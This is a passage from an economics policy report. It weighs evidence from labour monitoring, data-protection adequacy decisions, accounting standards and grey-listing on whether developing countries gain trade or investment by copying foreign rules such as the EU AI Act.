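After the collapse, Bangladesh required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. The state enforced the rule weakly, and many factories barely complied. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau persuaded the Alliance, a group of 29 clothing companies, to choose at random which suppliers would face enforcement first. The Alliance gave half of 84 factories a little training and six months of close monitoring, with compulsory reports and visits. The same law applied to the other half, but the Alliance did not yet check whether they complied.

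Compliance improved by 0.22 standard deviations in the monitored factories, mostly because committees met more often and assessed more risks. An index of physical safety improved by 0.16 standard deviations. Both effects are small. The first would move an average factory past roughly 9 percent of the others, and the second past roughly 6 percent. In the 62 factories with clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16 percent.

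Boudreau found no evidence that the monitoring lowered wages or reduced jobs, and the data rule out a loss of labour productivity larger than about 2 to 3 percent. But the benefits went mainly to well-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not become safer, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. After nine to ten months, the monitored factories still complied better, but the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically significant.

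These findings matter for a country that copies a foreign AI law but has no regulator able to enforce it. The same law covered all 84 factories, but it had more effect where a customer was checking. Foreign clients might do the same for AI suppliers, though they would have no reason to check companies that sell only at home. The weak results in badly managed factories also suggest that enforcement cannot replace basic management skills. A company that keeps no orderly records of its software will not become good at documenting risks just because an inspector asks it to.

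The trial ran for less than a year, which was too short to show whether such a requirement eventually closes factories. All its factories supplied large foreign companies, so it left out the small subcontractors most likely to close.

### Supplier codes in Costa Rica

Multinationals often make their suppliers follow codes of conduct, whatever local law requires. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues (2021) studied what happened in Costa Rica when multinationals enforced labour standards on their local suppliers. According to Boudreau's summary, workers at the affected suppliers earned more, but the suppliers' sales and employment fell. The gains therefore went to people who kept their jobs, while some of the losses fell on the suppliers and on people they would otherwise have employed.

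Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues also modeled the whole economy, including firms that never dealt with a multinational, and concluded that the country gained overall. That conclusion depends more heavily on assumptions than the measured changes at suppliers do. The study is still useful for AI policy because it shows how a requirement can help a country overall while its exporters shrink.

Foreign pressure had a different result in Indonesia, where campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok led the government to raise minimum wages. Harrison and Scorse (2010) found large increases in real wages and some costs for firms, but no significant loss of jobs. However, the reforms in Bangladesh and Indonesia both raised the minimum wage, which an AI safety law would not do.

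### No lottery for national laws

No experiment has assigned a national law at random. A law usually takes effect across a whole country at once, so a proper trial would need dozens of governments willing to let a lottery decide whether they adopted it. The closest researchers have come is Boudreau's trial, which randomly assigned who would enforce an existing law and on whom.

A national law can have effects that trials on individual firms miss. If it raises every local firm's costs, prices may rise, clients may move to another country, and surviving firms may take over the customers of those that close. The Ugandan trial detected a market-wide effect because it treated whole villages. Farmers there who sold to ordinary traders earned an estimated 6.6 percent more than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they could now threaten to sell to the new company. The result was only marginally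 significant.

Governments could still use lotteries to study the effects of AI rules as they introduce them. If Kenya passed an AI law, for example, its regulator could draw lots to decide which firms to inspect in the first year, as the Alliance staggered its programme in Bangladesh. Comparing firms inspected early with those inspected later would show what enforcement costs them and whether it wins them foreign clients. The comparison would not show how the law affected Kenya's total exports, because any reputation the law earned abroad would affect both groups.

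## Data protection laws as the closest precedent

Data protection law resembles AI regulation more closely than rules for peanuts or garment factories do, because it governs the same kinds of exports, such as outsourcing, software and digital finance. Many governments copied the EU's version, the GDPR, and the EU rewards some countries by letting personal data flow to them freely, so economists can study both groups. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, see the EU's AI Act spreading in much the same way as the GDPR.

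The GDPR applies to nearly every business that keeps records about people, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A developing country that copies the GDPR therefore probably burdens more small firms than one that copies the AI Act. Data laws also restrict sending personal data abroad, whereas the AI Act does not limit selling a system to a neighbouring country.

### How a country wins recognition

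The EU grants this free flow of data through an adequacy decision. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes the decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, representatives of the EU countries approve the decision, and the Commission adopts it. Personal data can then move to the approved country as freely as it moves within the EU. The Commission must review its decisions periodically and can withdraw them.

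A country needs more than a good data protection law to receive an EU adequacy decision. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club*, explain that the European Commission also considers the rule of law, the state's access to personal data and whether an independent regulator works effectively. The Commission chooses which countries to negotiate with partly on political grounds. Many countries with laws modelled on the GDPR therefore have no adequacy decision. Ferracane, González Ugarte and van der Marel, in *The Brussels effect in Africa*, count 36 African countries with comprehensive data protection laws in 2023, most of them resembling the GDPR. None of the 36 had an adequacy decision.

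The United States has no general data protection law, yet the EU has recognised it three times. Each arrangement covered only American companies that certified their own compliance, so firms with no European business could ignore it. Every other country needed a comprehensive law first. Recognition can also end suddenly. The EU's highest court struck down the first American arrangement in 2015 and the second in 2020, when more than 5,300 companies had signed up to it.

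### Argentina, Brazil and Kenya

Argentina, recognised in 2003, and Brazil, recognised in 2026, are the only developing economies with an EU adequacy decision. Uruguay received one in 2012, but the World Bank now classifies it as high-income. Brazil's data protection law took effect in 2020, and the EU opened the formal adequacy procedure in September 2025. *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that the Commission and Brazil adopted matching decisions on 26 and 27 January 2026. *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* (Duball) describes the EU's decision as part of a wider free trade partnership with Brazil and other Latin American countries.

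Kenya's data protection law, passed in 2019, largely mirrors the GDPR, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*. Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, stressed that recognition also depends on having an independent regulator. Talks with the EU began in 2024 and reached a technical conclusion in November 2026. *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) calls the arrangement the first such partnership between the EU and an African country. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) lists outsourcing, financial services, research and digital technology among the sectors that could benefit. But Kenyan companies cannot yet rely on the deal because neither side has formally adopted its decision, according to Musoba's *Kenya and EU Advance Data-Transfer Pact*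 (2026).

### What firms elsewhere must do

A firm in a country without recognition needs another legal basis for receiving personal data from the EU. Many use *standard contractual clauses*, contract terms written by the Commission. Multinationals can adopt *binding corporate rules*, which cover transfers within their own group once European regulators approve them. An independent outsourcing company in Accra cannot use these, so it has to sign clauses with its European clients. It may also have to hire specialists and auditors, and the clauses need redrafting whenever the processing changes. It could instead ask each person for consent, but the European Data Protection Board considers that route restrictive, especially for large-scale transfers.

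These costs are partly fixed, so they are a heavier burden for small firms. Ferracane and colleagues also cite a study by Frey and Presidente that found the GDPR cut firms' profits by about 8 percent and their sales by 2 percent. Recognition would remove only part of that burden. The Accra company would no longer need the transfer clauses, but its clients would still require it to protect their customers' data.

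### Digital trade after recognition

Ferracane, Hoekman and their co-authors estimated how adequacy decisions changed digital trade between 1995 and 2020. Their gravity equation includes constants for each country in each year and for each pair of countries. It also includes a steady trend for each pair, so that growth already under way would not count as an effect of an adequacy decision. Their main definition of digital trade covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications, IT services and electronic equipment.

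They examined total digital trade between two countries and, separately, whether trade in digital sectors grew faster than trade in other sectors between the same two countries. The table converts the coefficients from both comparisons into percentages.

| Trade between | Change in total digital trade | Change in digital trade relative to other trade |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and the United States | +8% | +8% (marginally significant) |
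| The EU and other recognised countries | +2% (not significant) | +9% |
| The United States and other recognised countries | +8% | +9% |
| Recognised countries other than the United States | −4% (not significant) | +3% (not significant) |

The gains in the third row arise because recognised countries may pass Europeans' data on to one another. Ferracane and colleagues suggest that American companies are best able to use this freedom because they can rearrange their supply chains around it.

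The two comparisons give different results for trade between the EU and recognised countries other than the United States, the category that matters most to a developing economy. If Argentina's digital trade with Europe had held steady while its other trade with Europe shrank, the second comparison would show a gain and the first would not. The 9 percent estimate is therefore weaker evidence of extra exports than it appears. It also falls to an insignificant 3 percent under a broader definition of digital trade that adds finance, professional services and administrative support. Administrative support includes call centres, so the estimate gives outsourcing companies little reason to expect the gains they hope for from Kenya's deal.

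The sample contains very little evidence about poorer countries. The trade data leave out Uruguay and five small European territories, so the estimates for recognised countries other than the United States rest on Switzerland, Canada, Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and Japan. The study compares Argentina with a synthetic control built from other Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. After 2003, their total digital trade was about the same, but Argentina traded more than the control with the EU and other recognised countries and less with the United States. This suggests that recognition redirected trade without increasing it. However, the control could be matched only on data from 1995 to 2003, and Argentina's currency collapsed in 2002. In Israel, recognition was associated with a clear rise in total digital trade.

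An earlier working paper, *Digital trade, data protection and EU adequacy decisions*, estimated the gain at 6 to 14 percent and attributed most of it to the United States. The later range of 7 to 9 percent is narrower, but it comes from the comparison with other sectors. In the first comparison, there is still a gain only where the United States is involved.

The EU also does not choose partners at random. Ferracane and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the Commission's justice department runs the process and is well insulated from business lobbying. They found no significant difference in digital trade between recognised countries and others before the decisions. But Brazil's recognition came with a free trade deal that could raise digital trade by itself, and Kenya's talks belong to a wider programme that includes 3,000 kilometres of planned fibre cable. If Kenya's digital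 exports rise after recognition, economists will find it hard to tell how much of the increase came from the adequacy decision.

### Copied laws and trade within Africa

The African study examines the effect of data laws themselves in 54 countries. Two of its three authors also worked on the adequacy study. It sorts the countries' rules on sending personal data abroad into three models. The *open* model places no restrictions on transfers, usually because the government has not yet regulated them. The *conditional* model, which the EU promotes, allows transfers under conditions such as consent or approved contracts. The *control* model requires local processing or government permission, as in China. In 2023, 14 African countries had the open model, 26 the conditional model and 14 the control model.

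The researchers tested whether trade in digital services between two countries grew faster or slower than trade in other services once both had the same model. They separately tested the effect of both countries having a comprehensive data protection law. Their data include services trade within Africa but not between Africa and Europe.

In the 2024 draft, country pairs that shared the open model had about 11 percent more digital services trade, while pairs that shared the conditional model had 6 to 8 percent less. When both countries had a comprehensive law, their digital services trade was another 8 to 10 percent lower. Pairs of low-income countries drove this result. The study also found a significant loss for pairs from different income groups, such as Kenya and Malawi, but not for pairs of middle-income countries, such as Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers suggest that firms in low-income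 countries are less able to absorb compliance costs, but they had no data on those costs.

The published article, *The Brussels effect in Africa* (2025), estimates that open data flows across the continent would increase trade in digital services within Africa by 10.3 percent, or around $125 million, an average of about $2.3 million per country. The article's draft applied its percentage to all such trade, although some pairs of countries already had open data transfers, so the dollar total is best read as an upper limit.

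The trade figures are a serious weakness. Few African countries record services trade in detail, so the database fills many gaps with estimates, some of them from gravity models, and the researchers urge caution as a result. If compliance costs were reducing trade, the control model, which has the strictest rules, should reduce it most, yet it had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that governments may not enforce it. But weak enforcement would also lower the cost of complying with the milder rules, so the losses under the conditional model may partly reflect something else that changed in those countries.

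*Numbers Dont Lie* (2024), another gravity study of all 54 African countries, also found that restrictive regulation reduces digital trade between them. It covers digital trade rules in general, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from data protection laws.

A country can protect data at home without restricting transfers abroad. An earlier study of 143 economies, described in the African study's draft, found that digital services trade gained most when open transfers were combined with strong domestic protection. African governments have moved towards open transfers in the Digital Trade Protocol of their continental free trade area, but they left the exceptions to be defined in a later annex.

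### Why both findings can be true

When the EU recognises a country's data protection law, it removes a cost it imposes on sending data there from Europe. Copying the EU's law gives local firms new duties and, if the copy includes the transfer rules, makes it harder to send data to neighbouring countries. A country could therefore gain trade with Europe from recognition but lose trade within its region from copying the law.

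Neither study measures the full effect of adopting an EU-style law. In the adequacy study, the constants for each country and year absorb any general effect of a new domestic law, so the 7 to 9 percent is the gain from recognition alone, before subtracting what the law costs. The African study's constants likewise absorb any change in a country's total digital exports, so its estimates show only that countries with similar laws traded less with each other, relative to their trade with everyone else. Neither study estimates what happens to a country's exports to Europe if it copies the EU's law but never gains recognition, which is what a government considering such a law would most like to know.

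A low-income country that trades mostly within its region could lose digital exports even after the EU recognises its data protection law. Suppose a country sells $200 million of digital services a year to the EU and $50 million to African neighbours with similar laws. If recognition raises sales to the EU by 9 percent and shared laws lower sales to the neighbours by 8 percent, the country gains $18 million and loses $4 million. With the same percentages, a country that sells $20 million to the EU and $60 million to its neighbours gains $1.8 million and loses $4.8 million. This is a rough calculation that uses invented trade figures and treats relative changes as absolute ones.

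The losses can also come years before the gains. Kenya has had an EU-style data protection law since 2019, and its firms are still waiting to benefit. Firms in most other African countries with such laws have no prospect of benefiting yet.

The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, so a government that copies it today is in the same position as a country with a data protection law but no adequacy decision. The African results on comprehensive laws are therefore a closer guide than the adequacy results. The losses linked to data transfer conditions are less relevant because the AI Act has no such conditions.

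ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), an advocacy paper from an American think tank, urges governments not to adopt EU-style AI and data rules wholesale and calls the Brussels effect a form of coercion. The African study gives this advice some support, at least for low-income countries. "Coercion" is a strong word for Kenya, whose government negotiated for two years to win recognition, but the cost of going without recognition does put pressure on exporting countries.

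### Venture funding after the GDPR

The best evidence on data law and investment comes from Europe and the United States. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the two places before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States. They found a similar gap between the EU and the rest of the world, so an American boom is unlikely to explain the result. The fall was largest in the first six months, and part of it lasted into 2019. The effect was strongest for new companies, data-related companies and those selling to consumers, according to their journal article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*.

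*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares how American and EU investors responded to the GDPR, using data on deals from 2014 to 2019. After the law took effect, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21 percent relative to deals in American companies, and the amounts invested fell by 13 percent. For deals by EU investors, the number fell by 13 percent and the amounts by 4.5 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals that Europeans led. This fits the explanation that distant investors find it harder to judge whether a start-up complies with a new law, and so rely on local partners.

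In a revised version of that paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR (a triple difference). Financing rounds with American investors and no EU participants fell by 19.2 percent in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the comparison groups. This is stronger evidence than the earlier estimates, because a general slump in European venture funding would have affected both kinds of industry. But the estimate would overstate the total loss if American investors moved their money from data-heavy start-ups to other European ones.

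A developing economy might suffer more than Europe did. Its start-ups often depend on foreign funds, and few large local investors could lead deals instead. But much of the GDPR's effect may have come from uncertainty about a law that courts had not yet interpreted. Investors now know the GDPR well, so a faithful copy of it might deter them less than the original did. The AI Act is still too new for investors to know it that well.

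### Paying for a regulator

These trade and investment estimates leave out what governments spend on enforcement. An adequacy decision requires an effective, independent regulator, and a government has to keep funding it because the Commission reviews these decisions periodically. Much of the expense is fixed, because even a small country needs lawyers, investigators and technical staff.

Suppose a regulator costs $3 million a year, recognition raises digital exports to the EU by 9 percent, and exporters keep 20 percent of the extra sales as profit. The country would need about $167 million of digital exports to the EU for the extra profit to match the regulator's budget:

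3 ÷ (0.09 × 0.20) ≈ 167

These inputs are illustrative. Counting the extra wages as well as the profit would lower the threshold, and citizens may value the protection for its own sake. But for a country with $20 million of such exports, the extra profit would be only $360,000 a year.

If a government passed the law but barely enforced it to save money, honest firms would still pay to comply, and the country would have little chance of recognition. Okolo and Raji note that critics of the Brussels effect worry about whether poorer countries can enforce copied rules. The African study recommends technical assistance for lower-income countries, and its draft suggests that the African Union's convention on data protection could help regulators cooperate across borders. Sharing investigators or legal guidance would spread some of the fixed cost.

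An AI regulator would need many of the same staff as a data regulator, as well as people who can test software. A country that already has a data regulator could add AI to its duties for less than the cost of a new agency.

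## Investment after countries adopt foreign standards

A country that adopts a foreign standard might attract capital even if its exports stay flat. It might also lose capital, as Europe's start-ups lost American venture funding after the GDPR. The effect probably depends on the kind of capital.

A company that makes a foreign direct investment (FDI) can inspect the business beforehand and control it afterwards. It cannot leave quickly, so it cares what the rules will cost over many years. Portfolio investors buy shares or bonds without taking control. They can usually sell within days, and they know a company mainly through its published accounts, so disclosure rules matter most to them. Banks that lend abroad answer to their own regulators for the clients they accept, so they may avoid a whole country because of its reputation, even if many of its borrowers are sound.

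### Quality certificates and FDI

In *The impact of ISO 9000 diffusion on trade and FDI*, Clougherty and Grajek (2008) tested whether foreign companies invest more in countries where more firms hold ISO 9000 certificates. They used the inward and outward investment that OECD countries reported for 1995 to 2002.

Certificates might signal quality to investors as they do to foreign buyers. Ecolab, an American cleaning-products company, learned only after buying ChemLawn, a lawn-care firm, that the firm's managers and workers were unproductive. Certificates can also help a company building its own factory find reliable local suppliers.

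The table shows the changes in FDI and exports associated with a doubling of certificates, calculated from the coefficients in Clougherty and Grajek's 2006 working paper. The FDI figures use certificates in the country receiving the investment, and the export figures use certificates in the exporting country.

| Flow | Main estimate | Check using year-to-year changes |
|---|---|---|
| FDI from rich to developing countries | +11% | +8% (marginally significant) |
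| FDI between rich countries | −2% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |
| Exports from developing to rich countries | +8% | +4% |
| Exports between rich countries | −1% (not significant) | −3% (not significant) |

The difference between rich and developing countries was expected. Rich countries have more banks, trade associations and export agencies that introduce foreign companies to good local firms, so investors learn more from a certificate in poorer countries.

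The estimated increase in FDI in developing countries is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from less than 1 percent to about 22 percent. The average host economy in that group had a GDP of about $215 billion, so the result describes large middle-income economies better than poor ones. The gain in exports conflicts with the pair's 2014 study, in which ISO 9000 was a trade barrier for countries with few certificates.

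Investment can also lead to certification, since multinationals often require suppliers to be certified. According to the World Bank, foreign firms introduced ISO 9001 to Tunisia's car-parts industry, which provides 14 percent of the country's exports. Clougherty and Grajek argue that investment from one country is unlikely to change the host country's total number of certificates. They also found no sign that next year's certificates predicted this year's investment, which would have suggested that investment was driving certification.

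These checks do not rule out a reform that raises both certificates and investment. A government preparing to join the EU in those years might have opened its markets and strengthened its courts while its firms rushed to get certified. Clougherty and Grajek's fixed effects for country pairs and years would not remove the effect of such reforms, so their estimate for certificates may include part of it. Naumann and colleagues (2024) also find that certification draws FDI from developed to developing countries, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

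A certificate's credibility also depends on the organisation that issues it. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (2018) argues that certificates from developing countries' own certification bodies send a weaker signal than those from rich countries, and that international recognition of the accreditors strengthens the signal. The study concerns trade, but investors have the same reason to doubt an unknown auditor.

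### Accounting standards and FDI

International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are a common set of rules for company accounts. They are a better guide than ISO 9000 to what happens when a country writes a foreign standard into law, because governments imposed IFRS, whereas ISO 9000 spread mainly because firms chose it. By 2020, 144 jurisdictions required companies listed on their stock exchanges to use IFRS, according to *IFRS*, a research review by Becker, Bischof and Daske (2021).

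Shared accounting standards should make it easier for investors to compare a Ghanaian company with a Brazilian one. Gordon, Loeb and Zhu (2012), in *The impact of IFRS adoption on foreign direct investment*, found that countries that adopted International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) received more foreign direct investment (FDI), especially developing economies. Johnson, Vu and Im (2016), in *International Accounting Standards and Foreign Direct Investment*, also found an increase in FDI, using data on 136 countries from 2002 to 2013, but part of it depended on the quality of a country's regulation.

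Owusu, Mohd Saat and colleagues (2017) dispute this in *Do Accounting Standards Matter for Foreign Direct Investment in Developing Countries?*, a study of 116 developing countries from 1996 to 2013. A simple regression showed a strong link between IFRS and FDI. The link disappeared when they took into account how much FDI each country had received in the previous three years and allowed for the possibility that governments adopt IFRS to attract funds. Countries that already receive a lot of FDI tend to keep receiving it, which can look like an effect of accounting rules in a simple regression.

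In a companion paper, Owusu, Mohd Saat and colleagues (2017), in *IFRS Adoption, Institutional Quality and Foreign Direct Investment Inflows*, asked whether the effect depends on a country's institutions. They averaged six World Bank governance indicators, such as the rule of law and control of corruption, into a score from −2.5 (worst) to 2.5 (best). Their results imply that

change in the logarithm of FDI (as a share of GDP) after adoption = 0.006 + 0.575 × institutional score

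The table applies this formula to countries with different scores.

| Institutional score | Position in the sample | Implied change in FDI after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| −1.05 | One standard deviation below average | −45% |
| −0.37 | Average | −19% |
| 0 | Somewhat above average | +1% |
| 0.32 | One standard deviation above average | +21% |

Adoption therefore appears to help only countries with better institutions than the average developing economy. The losses in the upper rows are too large to take literally, because the formula fits a straight line to very different countries. When the team tested the six indicators separately, none of them significantly changed the effect of IFRS. The sample follows the United Nations' definition of a developing country and includes an economy with a GDP of $93,000 per person, so the gains may come partly from rich, well-governed countries.

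Institutions had a much larger association with FDI than accounting rules did. A country whose institutional score was one standard deviation higher received about 60 to 90 percent more FDI relative to GDP, depending on the version of the model. IFRS by itself had no significant effect.

Accounting standards may cover few of the businesses that foreign companies invest in. Dong (2014), in *Discussion of "Convergence of Accounting Standards and Foreign Direct Investment"*, gives the example of Switzerland, where 185 of roughly 400,000 registered enterprises used International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) in 2005. A foreign company's Swiss branch follows its parent's accounting practices anyway. Dong also suggests that investment could cause adoption, because foreign investors ask companies for accounts they can understand. Gresilova (2019), in *Chicken or Egg?*, a student thesis covering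 135 countries, found signs that developing countries gained most from adopting IFRS and that foreign direct investment made countries more likely to adopt it.

Portfolio investors, who rely more on published accounts, should respond more strongly. Becker and colleagues conclude that IFRS benefited capital markets in the short run, but that the financial crisis that began in 2007 makes it hard to tell whether the benefits lasted. They add that governments often introduced IFRS together with other securities law reforms, which makes their effects hard to separate. According to IAS Plus' *Research shows impacts of IFRS adoption on global funds flows* (2011), a study of foreign mutual funds found that the effect of compulsory IFRS on their investments depended on the institutional environment.

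### Certificates that stand in for institutions

ISO 9000 seems to attract investment where institutions are weak, while IFRS seems to do so only where they are fairly strong. Differences in enforcement could explain this. A factory in a country with poor courts can hire a respected foreign auditor to certify it, and an investor can trust the certificate without trusting the government. Investors in a company that must use IFRS depend on local auditors, regulators and judges to catch false accounts. Becker and colleagues report that common accounting standards often fail to bring benefits where they do not fit the rest of a country's regulatory system, especially if enforcement suffers.

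Comparing the ISO and IFRS studies suggests that certificates themselves account for some of the foreign direct investment in the ISO studies, while institutions account for most of the effect attributed to accounting standards in the early IFRS studies. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different countries and years and use different methods.

An AI law resembles IFRS more than ISO 9000 because it relies on the state for enforcement. If a government with a weak regulator copied the EU's AI Act, investors would have little reason to believe that local firms complied. A firm there might reassure them more by paying for a credible outside audit.

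### Banking rules as reassurance

Some governments adopt foreign rules mainly to reassure investors, even if the rules suit local conditions badly. The Basel standards, which set how much capital banks should hold against their risks, are a possible example. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators mostly from large economies, designed them for banks that operate internationally. Countries outside the committee have no duty to follow them, and many may not need them because their banks do little more than take deposits and make simple loans. Jones and Zeitz (2017) studied the spread of the standards outside the committee in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*.

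That explains why a government might adopt the rules, but not whether investors respond. If investors do reward adoption, a country could gain by copying the rules and barely enforcing them, at least until a bank failed. If formal adoption doesn't sway them, the country pays for complex supervision and gets little in return. Many poorer countries have few skilled bank supervisors, and checking compliance with rules for complex trading leaves them less time to check ordinary loans.

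International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) offer some evidence on how foreign banks respond to familiar requirements. Tawiah and Oyewo (2024), in *The effect of IFRS adoption on bank internationalisation*, studied 98 countries over nine years and found that the use of IFRS was associated with more foreign investment in banking, because it made regulatory compliance easier. They concluded that in developing countries IFRS also signals better financial reporting. A foreign bank has to report on all its subsidiaries to its home regulator, so it benefits more from common rules than a foreign hotel owner does. A multinational that already runs its AI systems under European rules might benefit in the same way if the host country would otherwise write different rules.

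### The money-laundering list

Efforts to stop money laundering provide the clearest measure of what a country loses by falling short of an international standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards, and its "grey list" publicly names countries with serious gaps in their controls. The list places no formal restrictions on transactions, but foreign banks may check clients from listed countries more closely or drop them.

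Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to account for. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. FDI fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9 percent, and other investment, which includes bank loans and deposits, by 3.6 percent. These three figures add up to more than the total because they estimated each one separately.

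In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Verastegui Lira (2026) later found a much smaller drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points by comparing inflows just before and just after countries joined the FATF's list. The short window makes it less likely that a slow economic decline explains the drop. But the FATF evaluates a country before listing it, so some investors may leave early, which this comparison would miss. The larger estimate may instead overstate the effect, because countries with poor financial controls often have political or economic troubles that also drive capital away.

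*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* finds that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list. The paper links this to lasting problems in correspondent banking, in which a large foreign bank makes payments on behalf of a smaller local one. A foreign bank that has closed a local bank's account may see little profit in reopening it for a small market.

These losses can fall even on countries that have adopted the standard. Grey-listed countries generally have laws against money laundering, but the FATF also judges whether the laws work in practice. A country could copy the standard faithfully and still be listed because its police and prosecutors rarely enforce it. Enforcement and reputation therefore account for much of the effect, although governments could not meet the standard without passing laws.

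The list is also powerful because international payments pass through a small number of large banks, which risk heavy fines at home if they handle criminal money. The AI Act does not rank countries by their laws, and a Dutch bank does not break it simply by buying software from a country without an AI law. Unless rich countries create something similar for AI, governments that decline to copy the Act should not expect comparable losses.

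### Whether investors seek looser rules

Tests of the haven theory, most of them on pollution, give it only partial support.

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, studied how American multinationals responded to stricter air pollution rules under the Clean Air Act. The rules led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The weaker haven effect predicts this shift abroad, but the companies did not expand disproportionately in developing countries.

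In *Moving to Greener Pastures?*, Eskeland and Harrison (2003) found little evidence that foreign investment in Mexico, Venezuela, Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire was concentrated in polluting industries. Foreign-owned factories also used cleaner energy than local ones, and less of it for the same output. A multinational may find it cheaper to build its standard modern plant everywhere than to design a dirtier version for a country with loose rules.

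Two studies of pollution rules in China found that foreign investors responded differently depending on where they came from, so average effects can mislead. *Are Foreign Investors Attracted to Weak Environmental Regulations?* (Dean, Lovely and Wang, 2009) examines where foreign companies set up joint ventures in the 1990s. In highly polluting industries, investors from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan favoured provinces with weak rules, but investors from richer countries such as the United States did not. *Does Environmental Regulation Drive Away Inbound Foreign Direct Investment?* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2016) examines the effect of stricter pollution rules that China imposed on selected cities in 1998. Foreign direct investment in those cities fell, mainly because investors from countries with weaker environmental protection than China's invested much less. Investors from countries with stricter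 protection barely reacted.

The Chinese rules applied in only some cities, so comparing those cities with the others isolates the rules' effect better than studies of whole countries can. Both groups had the same national institutions, so the fall in FDI probably comes from the rules. That fall may overstate the loss to China as a whole, because some investors could have chosen a different Chinese city.

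Research on labour rules is similarly mixed. Kucera (2002), in *Core Labour Standards and Foreign Direct Investment*, found no solid evidence that investors prefer countries with weaker workers' rights. Javorcik and Spatareanu (2005), in *Do Foreign Investors Care about Labor Market Regulations?*, found that European countries with more flexible rules on, for example, dismissals attracted more investment. The two studies measure different things. Freedom to form a union may go with stable politics and an educated workforce, which investors like, whereas strict dismissal rules directly raise the cost of shrinking a business. An AI law could have both effects, reassuring investors about how a country is governed while making each system more expensive to run.

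### Who the investor sells to

An investor's response should also depend on where its customers are. Clougherty and Grajek distinguish *horizontal* FDI, in which a company does abroad what it does at home, usually to serve the local market, from *vertical* FDI, in which it moves one stage of production to another country. Investment from rich to developing countries is more often vertical. Their data don't distinguish the two types, and neither do the data in most of the studies of accounting rules.

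Suppose Kenya copied the EU's AI Act, including its coverage of local companies whose clients are abroad. The table shows how this would affect four foreign investors.

| Investor | Extra cost of the Kenyan law | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A bank lending to Kenyans | High if it does not already follow similar rules elsewhere | Must give up its Kenyan customers |
| An outsourcing centre screening job applicants for German firms | Low, because it already has to meet European rules | Easy, but little reason to leave |
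| An outsourcing centre screening job applicants for American firms | High if its clients do not require similar controls | Easy |
| A data centre renting out computing power | Little or none directly | Hard once built |

The haven theory best fits the centre with American clients, which can move its work to Uganda. Moving would not free the bank from Kenyan rules, because any company lending to Kenyans would have to follow them, even from Uganda. The rules would raise costs for all these lenders, and the bank would leave only if the Kenyan market were too small to justify the expense.

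Investors in Chinese cities who already faced stricter rules hardly reacted to new ones, which is encouraging for the centre with German clients. If Kenya did not accept the European documents, the centre's main extra cost would be paperwork.

A government could use these differences to predict its own losses before passing a law. If most of its outsourcing centres serve clients in countries with lighter AI rules, the Chinese evidence suggests some of them would leave.

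## What has been observed of AI laws so far

It is too early to measure how a country's exports or investment change after it adopts an AI law, which would be the best evidence. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's in March, so neither country has completed a calendar year under its law. By comparison, the study of EU adequacy decisions covered 26 years of trade. The evidence so far covers which governments have legislated, how companies abroad have reacted to the EU's AI Act, and whether developers have kept products out of strict markets.

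### Which countries have legislated

The table shows the position of seven developing economies, with South Korea as a richer comparison.

| Country | Position in 2026 | Resemblance to the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law in force since March | Sorts systems by risk and lists 46 as high-risk |
| Peru | Law enacted in July 2023 | Sorts systems by risk, with weak oversight |
| Brazil | Bill still in the lower house in November | Sorts systems by risk and adds payments to copyright holders |
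| Kenya | Bill not passed by the end of July | Mandatory duties for AI providers |
| Nigeria | Bill not passed by the end of July | Mandatory duties for AI providers |
| India | Guidelines, plus binding rules for online platforms | Slight |
| South Africa | Government withdrew its draft policy in April | None |
| South Korea | Law in force since January | Similar language but lighter duties |

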